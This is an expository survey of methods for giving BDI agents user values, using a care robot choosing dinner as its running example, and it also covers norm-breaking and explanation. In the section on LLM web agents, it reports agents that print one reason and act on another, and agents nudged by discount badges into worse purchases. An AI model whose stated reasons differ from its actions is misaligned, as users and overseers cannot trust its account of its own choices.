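The agent that used the formula took the car 2,903 times, the motorcycle 1,026 times, the bus 764 times and the bicycle 307 times. All the differences in average satisfaction were statistically significant. But the simulation measured satisfaction with the same weights and probabilities the agent used to choose, so the agent was almost certain to score highest. Even so, its total satisfaction over all the runs was only about 3% higher than if it had always taken the car, and with a real user, errors in the designer's estimates could erase that gain.

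Nunes and Luck also worked out that Visser and colleagues' method would tie the car and the motorcycle for first place every time, because it cannot express trade-offs between softgoals or uncertainty about a plan's effects.

Like Cranefield and colleagues' model, the formula averages over possible outcomes, so it ignores how risky a plan is. Nunes and Luck mention a related limit, which is that their model can't represent how a single event, such as a crash, harms safety, speed and cost together. This doesn't affect the ranking, since a weighted sum of averages is the same whether or not the bad outcomes coincide, but it would matter to a user who mainly wanted to avoid having them all happen at once.

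### Plan values calculated at run time

BDI programmers often misuse context conditions to make an agent choose the plan they prefer. *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013) gives the example of an agent that should normally fly but take the train for trips under 500 km. A programmer may add "distance over 500 km" to the flying plan's context condition. This works until the train is full, when the agent can't fall back on a flight. Similarly, a robot whose plan for ordering pizza can only be used on weekends can't order one on a Tuesday when the freezer is empty.

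Padgham and Singh keep the context condition for deciding whether a plan is possible and add a separate description of how good the plan is. This description consists of a default value, a list of logical formulas with a value for each, and a rule for combining the values. The agent checks the formulas against its beliefs whenever it has to choose a plan. In their example, flying has a default of 5, but an airline with more than four stars gets 7 and a warning of volcanic ash gets -10. The train has a default of 3, which rises to 8 for a short trip.

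A description for the meal robot might look like this, with invented numbers that the robot adds to the default:

| Plan | Default | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Toast | 2 | none |
| Frozen meal | 5 | -3 if served yesterday |
| Pizza | 3 | +4 on her birthday; +1 on her birthday if her blood pressure is high |

On an ordinary evening, the frozen meal scores highest, with 5 points. The next day it drops to 2, and pizza scores highest with 3. If the frozen meal still has 5 points on her birthday, pizza scores highest with 7.

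If her blood pressure is high on that birthday, both of the pizza's formulas are true. Under one of Padgham and Singh's rules, a specific formula replaces any more general one that it implies, so the pizza gets 3 + 1 = 4 instead of the 8 it would get from adding everything up. The robot therefore serves the frozen meal. If there is none in the freezer, the robot tries pizza next, since it is still applicable.

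These preferences are the designer's, and Padgham and Singh say they are not dealing with those of individual users. Their work was partly motivated by simulation projects in which non-programmers comment on an agent's choices, for example by saying that people in a given situation would use another plan. Because the formulas are part of the plan's description, a tool could show such a person which ones were true and let her change them. The paper leaves testing this with non-programmers to future work and reports no experiment.

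The formulas also can't take later steps into account. The robot can't rate an expensive pizza lower to save money for a later sub-goal, whereas Visser and colleagues' summaries are designed to carry information about later steps up the tree. The formulas can't compare two options directly either, so a designer who thinks that a higher-rated airline is always better has to divide the ratings into bands and give each band a value.

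Another problem for a care robot is that health appears in the table only as an exception to the birthday rule. If the robot also has to decide whether the user should walk or drive to the shop, the designer has to write health into those plans separately.

### If it rains, I prefer delivery

People often attach conditions to their preferences. A CP-net (conditional ceteris paribus preference network) represents such statements without numbers. "Ceteris paribus" means "all else being equal". Someone who says she prefers delivery in the rain probably doesn't mean delivery at any price and from any shop. She means that she would rather have the same pizza delivered than collect it. The general form is:

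```
u : x ≻ x'
```

Given u, she prefers x to x', as long as everything else is the same. Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, write these statements as rules among the agent's beliefs. Suppose both pizza shops deliver, and the user prefers the local shop and, when it rains, delivery:

```
pizza(local, W)     >> pizza(multinational, W) :- true.
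pizza(S, delivered) >> pizza(S, collected)     :- raining.
```

The sign `>>` means she prefers the left side to the right. `W` and `S` can stand for anything, but each must stand for the same thing on both sides of a rule, so the rule compares the two sides with all else being equal. The agent tests the condition after `:-` against its beliefs, so the second rule has no effect on a dry evening.

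When it rains, these rules rank a delivered local pizza highest and a collected multinational pizza lowest. A local pizza that she has to collect and a delivered multinational pizza fall in between. These two are incomparable under the rules because they differ in both shop and delivery.

The agent looks for an undominated option, meaning one that no rule places below another available option. Here that is the delivered local pizza. If the local shop has no driver tonight, the two middle options are both undominated, and the agent takes whichever it finds first in its program and beliefs. It also takes the first option it finds if the rules contradict each other so that every option is worse than some other. The order of the program can therefore still determine the user's dinner, as it did in the first example, where she got toast every night.

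She could close the gap by stating a stronger preference, for the local shop regardless of how the pizza arrives. In the program, an underscore replaces each `W` in the first rule. A collected local pizza then ranks above a delivered one from the multinational, so she has made a trade-off between her comfort and her principles without putting a number on either. The condition can also include arithmetic, so she could add that the local pizza may cost at most five dollars more.

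Mohajeriparizi and colleagues give the example of an agent that orders a three-course meal. It has nine preference rules and chooses between two soups, two main courses and two wines, which makes eight possible meals. In a French restaurant, the agent prefers fish as the main course, vegetable soup with fish, and red wine with vegetable soup, and this is the only undominated meal. In an Italian restaurant with meat as the main course, it orders fish soup and white wine. In the worst case, the time to find the best option grows with the number of rules multiplied by the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a menu.

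An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers), tried converting preferences into a fixed order of plans before the agent runs. Its example program plans a holiday for a user who would rather not reserve anything when travelling. The program moves the driving plan above the flying plan because a flight needs a reservation. The order can also depend on the agent's reason for acting. When the agent reserves something for the journey, it tries online payment before cash, but when it reserves a hotel, it tries cash first. Ordering the plans in advance adds little work while the agent is running.

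The method assumes that the preferences rank all the plans, because every plan needs a position in the file. The holiday example doesn't quite meet that assumption. When travelling, this user also prefers to pay online, which the flying plan allows and the driving plan does not. Her listed preferences don't specify whether paying online matters more to her than avoiding a reservation, so the two plans are incomparable by the usual rules of CP-nets. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues leave such cases to future work and suggest that the agent could ask the user.

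### A value in the prompt

All of these methods require someone to describe the plans or state preferences between particular options. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can instead receive the user's value in its instructions and work out the steps itself. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents that operate websites: OpenAI's Operator and three others that ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

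The researchers built copies of six websites, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight search, and set 14 tasks such as buying milk or picking a restaurant for dinner. The prompt described Sarah, a 30-year-old, and named and defined one thing she values in her daily life. In some runs this was a broad value (universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation), and in others a more concrete preference (cost savings, vegan food, luxury, self-service, health or local businesses). Baseline prompts contained only the task. After removing runs that never reached the final page, the researchers had 220 runs with values, 152 with preferences and 55 with neither.

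The prompts changed what the agents chose. Some agents given universalism as a value picked organic products, and some given tradition favoured family-owned businesses. Agents given a value tended to explain how something on the page related to it, while agents given a preference were more likely to go straight to the matching filter.

To measure consistency, Gebreegziabher and colleagues split each run into pairs of successive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and compared the pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, against 0.08 for runs with different ones. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.17 is low. The score also compares clicks, so it is weak evidence about whether two agents made the same choice. They can reach the same carton of organic milk by different routes, or use the same route to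 buy different cartons.

The researchers also judged whether each agent's actions matched the stated value. Runs with matching actions took 1.77 more steps on average than runs without. The paper calls this a medium-to-large effect and reports an η² (the share of variation explained) of 0.13. However, its test statistic, F = 6.53 with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom, implies an η² of about 0.03, which is a small effect.

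Advertising had a larger effect. Six of the tasks showed badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular items, and agents with a value in the prompt took fewer steps on those tasks:

| Agent | Average steps without badges | Average steps with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 |

Operator's drop was not statistically significant. The badges appeared on only some tasks, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap, though a regression controlling for model and task type still found a significant reduction.

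Agents sometimes made worse choices when they took fewer steps. Agents shopping for a frugal Sarah chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. In one run for a vegan Sarah, an agent treated the word "vegetarian" in a café review as a sign of vegan-friendly food. A care robot that made this mistake could serve cheese to a vegan.

When no value was stated, the agents favoured low prices and high ratings. On average, the headphones they bought were at about the 9th percentile of the available prices, and the milk at about the 28th. This is a hidden ranking like the one in the toast program, except that no programmer wrote it and it can't be changed by swapping lines of code.

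The study can't show whether such an agent would be faithful to a real user's values, because Sarah is fictional and the researchers decided what counted as a match. In the shopping tasks, choosing the cheapest item or using a discount filter counted as frugal. But the prompt's definition of frugality includes the "resourceful use of existing resources", and a real Sarah might have repaired her old headphones or paid more for a pair that lasted. Each Sarah also had only one value, so the agents never had to choose between her health and her budget, as the meal robot does every evening.

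### Comparing the methods

| Method | What people have to supply | One value across unlike decisions | Inspecting the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranefield and colleagues | Effects of plans, targets, saliences, rate of decay | Yes, wherever plans have annotations | Possible, with some calculation |
| Visser and colleagues | Properties of plans, user's preferences | Only where plans share a property | Preferences are readable, summaries less so |
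| Nunes and Luck | Contributions, probabilities, weights | Yes, wherever plans have contributions | Possible, as a weighted sum |
| Padgham and Singh | A default, formulas and values for each plan | No, the designer repeats it in each plan | Easy for one plan at a time |
| Mohajeriparizi and colleagues | Preference rules | No, each kind of choice needs its own rules | Easy, including the gaps |
| Value in a prompt | A sentence and a definition | Partly, since the agent interprets it anew each time | Only through the reasons the agent prints |

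The methods differ greatly in how much people have to specify. Nunes and Luck's simulation needed 39 pairs of a probability and a contribution to describe four ways of getting to work. The restaurant agent used nine preference rules, and Sarah's agents needed one value and its definition. Something else determines whatever people leave out. With CP-nets it may be the order of the program, and with a language model it may be a bias toward discounts.

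Softgoals apply values most consistently across different kinds of task. As in the birthday cake example, a high weight for health affects choices of both food and transport, provided the designer has estimated how the plans for each contribute to health. With preference rules, the user would have to state a preference for each separately. A language model could in principle apply the value to both without being told to, which is its main attraction for a robot that faces many kinds of task. The web study offers some support for this, since the same six values influenced choices of milk, cafés and flights, but the agents also relied on ratings and discounts under quite different values.

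CP-nets are probably the easiest for a user to check. She can read that the robot prefers the local shop, object if that's wrong, and see which pairs of options she has never ranked. She can also inspect the weighted sum, but a contribution of 0.6 means little to someone who didn't choose the scale. A language model prints reasons in plain English, but its actions may not match them. One agent in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study wrote that it would look for a family-owned or long-established café because Sarah valued tradition. In other runs with the same stated intention, agents filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

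## Arguing from values and deciding when to follow a norm

Some of the agents that shopped for Sarah printed one reason and acted on another. An agent that chooses by argumentation is less likely to do this, because its reasons determine its choice. It constructs an argument for each available plan, looks for objections, and adopts a plan whose argument survives them. Whether an argument survives depends on how the agent ranks the values involved. Someone has to give the agent that ranking, but the plans don't need scores.

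An agent can reason about rules in the same way. The doctor's ban on weekday pizza had no obvious place in the meal tree, but an agent that can argue about the ban can follow it on most days and work out when to break it.

### The argument scheme

*Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2005) adds values to a BDI agent. It starts from a pattern of argument described by the philosopher Douglas Walton: an agent has a goal, some action is sufficient to reach it, and so the agent ought to do that action. The conclusion holds until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson and colleagues found the word "goal" ambiguous here. It could mean the direct result of the action, the state of affairs the agent was aiming at, or the value behind that aim. Their own scheme separates the three:

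```
In circumstances R,
do action A
to bring about state S,
which achieves goal G
and so promotes value V.
```

For example, the user has asked for pizza and the local shop is open (R), so the robot should order one (A). She will then have a pizza on the table (S), which achieves the goal of serving the meal she chose (G) and promotes the value of following her decisions (V).

A BDI agent already has most of these elements. The circumstances are the conditions for using a plan, the action is a plan from the library, and the goal is one of the agent's desires. Only the values are new, and they are the agent's reasons for having its desires.

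Atkinson and colleagues pair the scheme with eleven critical questions that an opponent, or the agent itself, can ask. They leave aside five more about language and logic. The questions fall into a few kinds:

| Point in dispute | An objection to ordering the local pizza |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The shop may be closed |
| Consequences | The pizza may not arrive tonight |
| Goal | A pizza with the wrong topping is not the meal she chose |
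| Value | She asked while confused, so serving it may not follow her decision |
| Alternatives | She would be just as happy with the multinational's pizza |
| Side effects | The salt is bad for her health |
| Lost opportunities | The money was for Friday's dinner with her sister |

The agent generates these objections from its beliefs. For example, it can object to a plan that it believes would have a side effect that demotes another value. Each belief about the world has a certainty from -1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), and an agent may assume a condition that it doesn't believe to be false. The robot can therefore argue for pizza without knowing whether the shop is open, but its argument is then open to the first objection in the table.

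The model also records how much each goal promotes or demotes a value, again as a number from -1 to 1. But the rules for constructing arguments only check whether this number is above zero, so a goal that slightly promotes health supports an argument just as well as one that saves the user's life.

### When an objection succeeds

To find out which arguments survive, Atkinson and colleagues use a value-based argumentation framework, which Bench-Capon had introduced in 2003. It consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and a value for each argument. It also has an audience, which here means a ranking of the values. The central definition is:

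```
A defeats B  when  A attacks B, and the audience does not
                   rank B's value above A's value
```

An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. Arguments about facts have the special value "truth", which every audience ranks first because nobody can choose what the facts are.

The agent then looks for a preferred extension, which is a set of arguments in which no member defeats another and the members together defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. The set must also be as large as possible. Each ranking gives exactly one such set, unless some arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. The arguments in the set become the agent's intentions.

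In the paper's example, Hal has lost his insulin and will die without it, and Carla has some in her house. Hal argues that he should break in because this would promote respect for life. Carla objects that it would violate respect for property and that she may die without her insulin. Hal knows that she has plenty, which defeats the second objection. Whether he may take the insulin then depends on whether the audience ranks life above property.

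Hal then offers to replace whatever he takes. This argument also rests on respect for property, so its attack on Carla's first objection succeeds whichever value ranks first, and Hal may take the insulin. A better plan can remove a conflict that a ranking would leave in place, so it helps to look for more options before ranking the ones at hand.

### Three dinners and two rankings

Suppose the care robot has three arguments about dinner:

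- Order the local pizza, because the user asked for it (following her decision).
- Serve the frozen meal, because it is the most nutritious (health).
- Serve toast, because it is the cheapest (wealth).

She will eat only one dinner, so each argument attacks the other two.

| Attack | Decision, then health, then wealth | Health, then decision, then wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza on frozen meal | Succeeds | Fails |
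| Frozen meal on pizza | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pizza on toast | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toast on pizza | Fails | Fails |
| Frozen meal on toast | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toast on frozen meal | Fails | Fails |
| **Accepted plan** | **Local pizza** | **Frozen meal** |

Under the first ranking, nothing defeats the argument for pizza. Swapping the top two values makes the robot serve the frozen meal instead.

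Suppose health still comes first, but the robot finds the freezer empty. This fact defeats the argument for the frozen meal. That leaves pizza and toast, and pizza wins because her decision ranks above her wealth.

The robot has not yet considered side effects. In Cranefield and colleagues' annotations, the local pizza lowers her health by 3 points. An objection based on this loss has health as its value, so it defeats the argument for pizza, and the robot serves toast. But toast lowers her health by 10 points, and if the robot raises the same objection to toast, no dinner option remains. The choice therefore depends on both the ranking and which objections the robot generates.

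### Checking whole plans

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) generates the arguments systematically, and for whole sequences of actions. The agent has a diagram of possible states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. Some arrows have labels for the values that the action promotes or demotes. The agent checks its plans against the diagram using modal logic, which here means ordinary logic with an extra operator for the results of actions:

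```
Do(a) p          p is true after action a
Do(a) Do(b) p    p is true after action a and then action b
```

If the second formula holds in the current state, then a followed by b is a plan for reaching p. Luo and colleagues add two more kinds of formula. One holds if the plan reaches the goal and at least one of its steps promotes a given value, and the other holds if the plan reaches the goal and at least one of its steps demotes a given value. Each promoted value becomes an argument for the plan, and each demoted value becomes an argument that blocks it.

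In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| Along the path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| Along the path, over the crosswalk, then through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

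The robot takes the third route because safety outranks the harm of getting wet. Luo and colleagues prove that an accepted set of arguments never supports two different plans, and that some accepted set always contains an argument based on the highest-ranked value at stake. The proofs assume that each action has only one possible result and that the agent has a single goal.

The method avoids overlooking an objection, but its results for the meal are still odd. Suppose each dinner is a single action, labelled with the signs of Cranefield and colleagues' annotations:

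| Value ranked first | Dinners the method accepts |
|---|---|
| Health | Frozen meal |
| Sustainability | Frozen meal, toast or local pizza |
| Following her decision | Any of the four |
| Wealth | None |

When her decision comes first, the method cannot distinguish toast from pizza, because both please her to some degree, and lower-ranked values don't break the tie. When wealth comes first, every dinner has a blocking argument that nothing can defeat, because every dinner costs something. Even toast, which costs one point, is blocked, so she is left without food.

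A plan that affects no value has no argument in its favour. The robot would therefore never take a route to the pharmacy that neither promoted nor harmed any value, even if it had to reject all the others.

### When a rule defeats its own purpose

A designer can enforce a norm by removing the forbidden action from the agent's options. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) compare this to putting bollards across the entrance to a park. The bollards protect people in the park by keeping cars out, but they also keep out the ambulance if someone there has a heart attack. A list of rules with penalties has a similar weakness, because nobody can foresee every exception.

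Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that agents reason about the values a norm is meant to serve. Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which promotes safety and progress. A driver who comes up behind a stationary obstacle can continue, slow down, stop, move into the right-hand lane or mount the pavement. The outcome also depends on what any oncoming driver does, so Bench-Capon and Modgil examine every combination of the two drivers' actions.

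| Action | With an oncoming car | With an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Hits the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |
| Stop | Loses progress | Loses progress |
| Change lane | Head-on collision unless the other driver reacts | No loss |
| Mount the pavement | Endangers pedestrians | Endangers pedestrians |

The actions in the first two rows obey the rule, but both damage a value that the rule is supposed to promote. If a car is coming, most drivers would still stop, since changing lanes means gambling that the other driver is more careful. If the road is empty, the driver should break the rule. The same reasoning favours using the right-hand lane over the pavement, where the car would put pedestrians at risk.

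This is a convincing case for breaking a rule, but it is an easy one because changing lanes on the empty road harms none of the values in the model, so the driver doesn't need to rank them. The model also assigns no value to obeying the law itself. A driver who broke rules whenever he could see no harm would be hard for others to predict, and much of the benefit of a traffic rule is that it makes drivers predictable. One could add predictability as another value, but the driver would then have to rank it against progress on every trip.

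The doctor's rule about weekday pizza is meant to protect the user's health. If the freezer is empty one Tuesday and the user has diabetes as well as high blood pressure, going without dinner may be more dangerous than the salt. The purpose of the rule then gives the robot a reason to order pizza. If the user just wants pizza, the reason comes from a different value, and whether the robot should order it depends on how that value ranks against health.

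Different rankings of values can also justify different norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil use one diagram for both the fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the parable of the prodigal son. In each story, one party works while the other plays and later asks for help. The ant refuses, which fits ranking justice above the grasshopper's life, while the father helps his son, which fits ranking mercy above justice.

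They accept that several rankings may be morally acceptable in a society, and suggest looking for them in court decisions and stories with a moral. They don't recommend extracting the rankings statistically from large sets of cases, because that method finds common rules, while a decision to break a norm concerns exceptions. A single ruling by a high court can settle such an exception. However, a care robot's user may disagree with the courts about personal choices, such as what she eats.

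### Norms and values inside the agent

Before a BDI agent can argue about a norm, it has to represent the norm and notice when it applies. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues describe an architecture for this called n-BDI. It keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores, called contexts, and gives each entry a degree between 0 and 1. Another context holds the norms the agent recognises, and a further one holds those that are currently relevant. The agent uses bridge rules to draw conclusions in one context from entries in others.

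In one example, a norm obliges firefighters to abandon a rescue that has become too risky. Three experts rate the norm's importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent combines these ratings into a value of 0.64. It believes to degree 0.5 that the present rescue is risky, so the norm is relevant to degree 0.32 (0.64 × 0.5). The agent also believes that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it cares equally about surviving and saving the victim. It weighs obeying the norm alongside these concerns, and gives the norm more weight the surer it is that the norm applies.

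Such an architecture can also have a context for values, which records how strongly a state of affairs promotes or demotes each value. The agent's choices then have to fit its user's values as well as society's norms. Two care robots could give the same rule about weekday pizza the same importance but treat it differently because one user cares mostly about her health and the other about making her own decisions.

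### Breaking a rule knowingly

Architectures like n-BDI require new software. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) instead turns each norm into a small goal-plan tree that existing BDI languages can run. In the example, a commuter can walk, drive, use a ride-sharing service or take public transport. A norm obliges passengers to have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The tree for this norm has three plans:

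- Travel without a ticket and risk the fine.
- Buy a ticket.
- Do nothing, if the norm doesn't apply to this traveller.

The programmer links the tree to the public transport plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each option also has valuings, which are short descriptions of what is good or bad about it, such as its speed and cost. The agent considers the drawbacks of obeying or breaking the norm when it first chooses how to travel. It picks a plan that no other available plan beats, much like an undominated option in a CP-net.

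The agent in the example prefers faster travel and, when speeds are equal, cheaper travel. If it values sustainability, it treats walking and public transport as one step faster than they are. A ride costs 3 units, driving costs 2, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor, which is below 1 if the agent values spending on the public good.

| Situation | Choice |
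|---|---|
| Has a car, doesn't value sustainability | Drives |
| Has no car, doesn't value sustainability | Shares a ride |
| Has no car, values sustainability, factor 0.5 | Takes the train with a ticket |
| Has no car, values sustainability, factor 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, driving is cheaper than both ticket and fine | Drives |

The third and fourth agents differ only in the factor. The ticket feels like 0.5 units to the third and 2 to the fourth, compared with 1.5 for the fine. An agent stops buying a ticket once the factor exceeds 1.5. An agent with a factor of 1.2 doesn't value public spending, by the paper's definition, but still buys a ticket because the fine would cost more.

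Winikoff and colleagues point out that embarrassment at being caught and the sense of being a good citizen also motivate people. They list loss of reputation among the valuings of travelling without a ticket, but the preference rules printed in the paper compare only speed and cost, so reputation has no effect on the choice. The fourth agent treats paying the fine as a cheaper way to travel, which is a poor model of how a care robot should treat a doctor's orders.

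For a norm that forbids an action, the programmer replaces the action with a link to the norm's tree. The doctor's rule would look roughly like this in Jason:

```
+!pizza_rule : applies & best(pizza_rule, disobey) <- order(pizza).
+!pizza_rule : applies & best(pizza_rule, obey)    <- true.
+!pizza_rule : not applies                         <- order(pizza).
```

`applies` is true on weekdays if the user has high blood pressure, and `best` checks that no available plan has a more preferred valuing. The second plan obeys the rule by doing nothing, since `true` is an empty step. This works for the paper's example, a ban on phone calls on the train, because the traveller can skip the call and still arrive. But if the robot skipped the pizza for a pizza dinner, it would obey the rule, carry on with its plan and have nothing to serve. A programmer could prevent this by making the second plan fail,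 so that the robot looks for another dinner.

Prohibiting a condition is harder than prohibiting an action. To obey a rule against letting her blood pressure exceed some level, the robot would have to predict which plans lead to that, and BDI platforms don't normally look ahead in this way. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that usually causes the condition, though they admit this is not the same thing. They demonstrate the approach on small examples and leave larger systems and running times to future work.

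### What a proof can show

A care robot that may break rules needs some guarantee that it won't break them for bad reasons. Formal verification can provide one by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property in every situation its model covers, while testing only covers the situations somebody tried.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) describes a BDI agent that controls an unmanned aircraft and uses ethical reasoning when its ordinary plans don't cover the circumstances. The agent compares its available plans by the ethical principles they violate and executes the most ethical one. The researchers verified that a prototype behaves unethically only when none of its available plans is more ethical. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) develops this into a general framework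 in which the agent uses a given ethical policy to choose the plan it believes is the most ethical available.

The guarantee depends on the policy, the agent's beliefs and the plans it has. Suppose a care robot's policy ranks "do not endanger the user's health" above "do not override the user's decision". A frozen meal is too salty for this user, but its description in the plan library lists no violation, so the robot serves it and the user becomes ill. The proof is still valid because the robot chose the most ethical plan according to its beliefs. The proof also wouldn't protect the user if the programmer had left a safer meal out of the library.

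Verification can also apply to software that supervises the robot and is separate from its main program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses an ethical "governor", which predicts the likely outcomes of the robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. The result depends on how well the governor predicts those outcomes.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee correctness. Some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. If a user and her daughter rank health and independence differently, a proof can show that the robot follows one of their rankings, but not that the ranking is right.

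### Strict priority or weighing

In the value-based frameworks above, no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one. Scores allow such trades, so a robot that uses them could turn off the heating in winter for the sake of sustainability. There are losses that a carer shouldn't accept, however large the gain. If a robot would sedate its user without her consent once the saving on night care was large enough, raising the required saving would not fix the design. Ranking her consent strictly above savings would, because no saving could then justify the sedative.

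Ranking the values also has practical advantages. The designer doesn't need a common scale for health and money, so changing the units can't change which dinner the robot chooses. The user can read a ranking of four values and object to it. The property to verify is also easy to state, for example that the robot never harms the user's health to save money while a harmless plan is available.

The objection to a strict ranking is that a trivial breach of the top value can decide everything. In the meal table, putting wealth first left the user hungry to save the single point that toast costs. Few people who say that health comes first mean that avoiding a pinch of salt matters more than everything else they want. Risk makes the problem worse, because almost anything the user might do, including walking to the shop, carries a small chance of a fall. If the robot counts such chances and ranks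 her safety first, safety decides nearly every question.

Weighing handles small breaches well because it takes their size into account. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare only the most preferred value affected by each action. They acknowledge that including degrees of promotion might be desirable, but say that researchers have not agreed on how to do it. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the earlier normative language N-2APL assumes that one high-priority item outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. Their own commuter agent also puts speed strictly before cost. If it doesn't value sustainability and has no car, it will share a ride even if that costs a hundred times as much as the train, because the train is one step slower.

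*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses a threshold test like the one Mercuur and colleagues described, but ties each threshold to how important the value is to the agent. Someone who cares a lot about the taste of coffee will refuse a bad cup that someone who cares little would drink. The test rules out trading one value against another as firmly as strict priority does, but it tolerates a small loss if the outcome stays above the threshold.

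This test has the same drawbacks as the earlier one, since it may reject every dinner or accept several. Wyner and colleagues call their definition strict and mention work on more lenient versions. They leave the choice between acceptable actions to future work.

A defender of strict priority can reply that the user goes hungry because the principle was badly written. The top of the ranking should be "do not endanger her health" or "do not leave her unable to pay the rent", and toast does neither. This is a good reply, and it suggests a sensible split, with strict priority for a few serious harms and weights for everything else. But it brings back some of the numbers that the ranking was supposed to avoid, because someone has to decide how much salt, or how large a chance of a fall, counts as endangering her.

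## Explaining an action by the values behind it

A user who asked for pizza and got a frozen meal may want to know why. Cranefield and colleagues expected values to make their robot's choices easier to explain, but they built no mechanism to explain them. Three of the four later designed one with Galina Sidorenko. This mechanism collects the reasons for an action from the goal-plan tree and the record of what the agent did. The user may discover from those reasons that the robot is wrong about what she values.

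### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The design follows the way people explain themselves to each other. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes three kinds of reason, which for the frozen meal might be:

- A belief: "There was a meal in the freezer."
- A desire: "I wanted you to have dinner by seven."
- A valuing: "I preferred the healthier meal."

Malle uses the term "valuing" for a reason that directly expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its result. A valuing can rest on a lasting value such as health, but it concerns the options at hand. For example, someone who loves good coffee may still prefer bad, free coffee at the end of the month, when money is short.

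BDI agents already have beliefs and desires. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add valuings, which are preferences between plans and can depend on the plans' value annotations. They cite experiments in which people used beliefs and desires to explain robots' behaviour as well as humans', so users should find such explanations familiar.

### The coffee example

Jo is an academic visiting another university, where there are three places to get coffee:

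| Source | Quality | Cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bad | None | A staff card is available |
| Ann's office | Good | None | Ann is in |
| Shop | Very good | High | Jo has money |

Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance. Suppose he has money and could use a staff card, but Ann is out. He goes to the shop, and somebody asks why.

The algorithm starts with the goal-plan tree and the trace, which is the list of actions performed so far. If the action in question isn't in the trace, the question makes no sense and gets no explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the choice that led to the action and collects three things:

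1. The condition of the chosen option. Jo had money.
2. The failed conditions of the other options. Ann was not in her office.
3. A preference over each option that was available but rejected. Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

If Ann had been in, the second step would have found nothing, and the third would have reported a preference over both other sources.

The algorithm also collects the goals above the action in the tree. It skips any goal that merely branches into alternatives, because "I wanted shop coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". It adds preparatory links, such as "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there". It also adds any failed attempts, so if Jo had walked to Ann's office and found she had just left for a meeting, the explanation for going to the shop would include this.

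A second algorithm turns these reasons into English. Its explanations sometimes include a drawback, for example that Jo chose the kitchen's coffee despite its quality because it was cheaper and closer, but they don't always. In one example where Jo starts near the shop, the explanation lists the shop's "better quality and distance" but leaves out its high price, even though price matters as much as quality.

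The same method can explain the robot's choice of dinner. Suppose the robot picks the frozen meal over toast. The explanation would be that the pizzeria was closed, there was a meal in the freezer, and the robot preferred the frozen meal to toast because the frozen meal was healthier for the user. This explanation is accurate as long as the robot used that preference to choose.

It would be false to attribute a preference to the Jason program that serves toast every night. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has a separate category for options that an agent considers in a fixed order, and explains those choices by their conditions alone. For the toast program, the whole explanation would be "There was bread," which is true but leaves out that the order of the file ranks money above health.

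### Which explanations people like

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations in two surveys. The first had 109 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups, told each group about a different choice by Jo, and asked everyone to rank five explanations. When Jo got his coffee from Ann's office, the explanations were roughly these:

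| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money |
| Vague valuing | This is the best coffee available |
| Specific valuing | It's better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in |
| Goal and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in |

Overall, participants preferred the first and third explanations. They liked the vague valuing least, except in the group where Jo had gone to the shop, whose coffee really was the best. Two groups ranked the combination of valuing and belief above the specific valuing, but the difference was not statistically significant in either.

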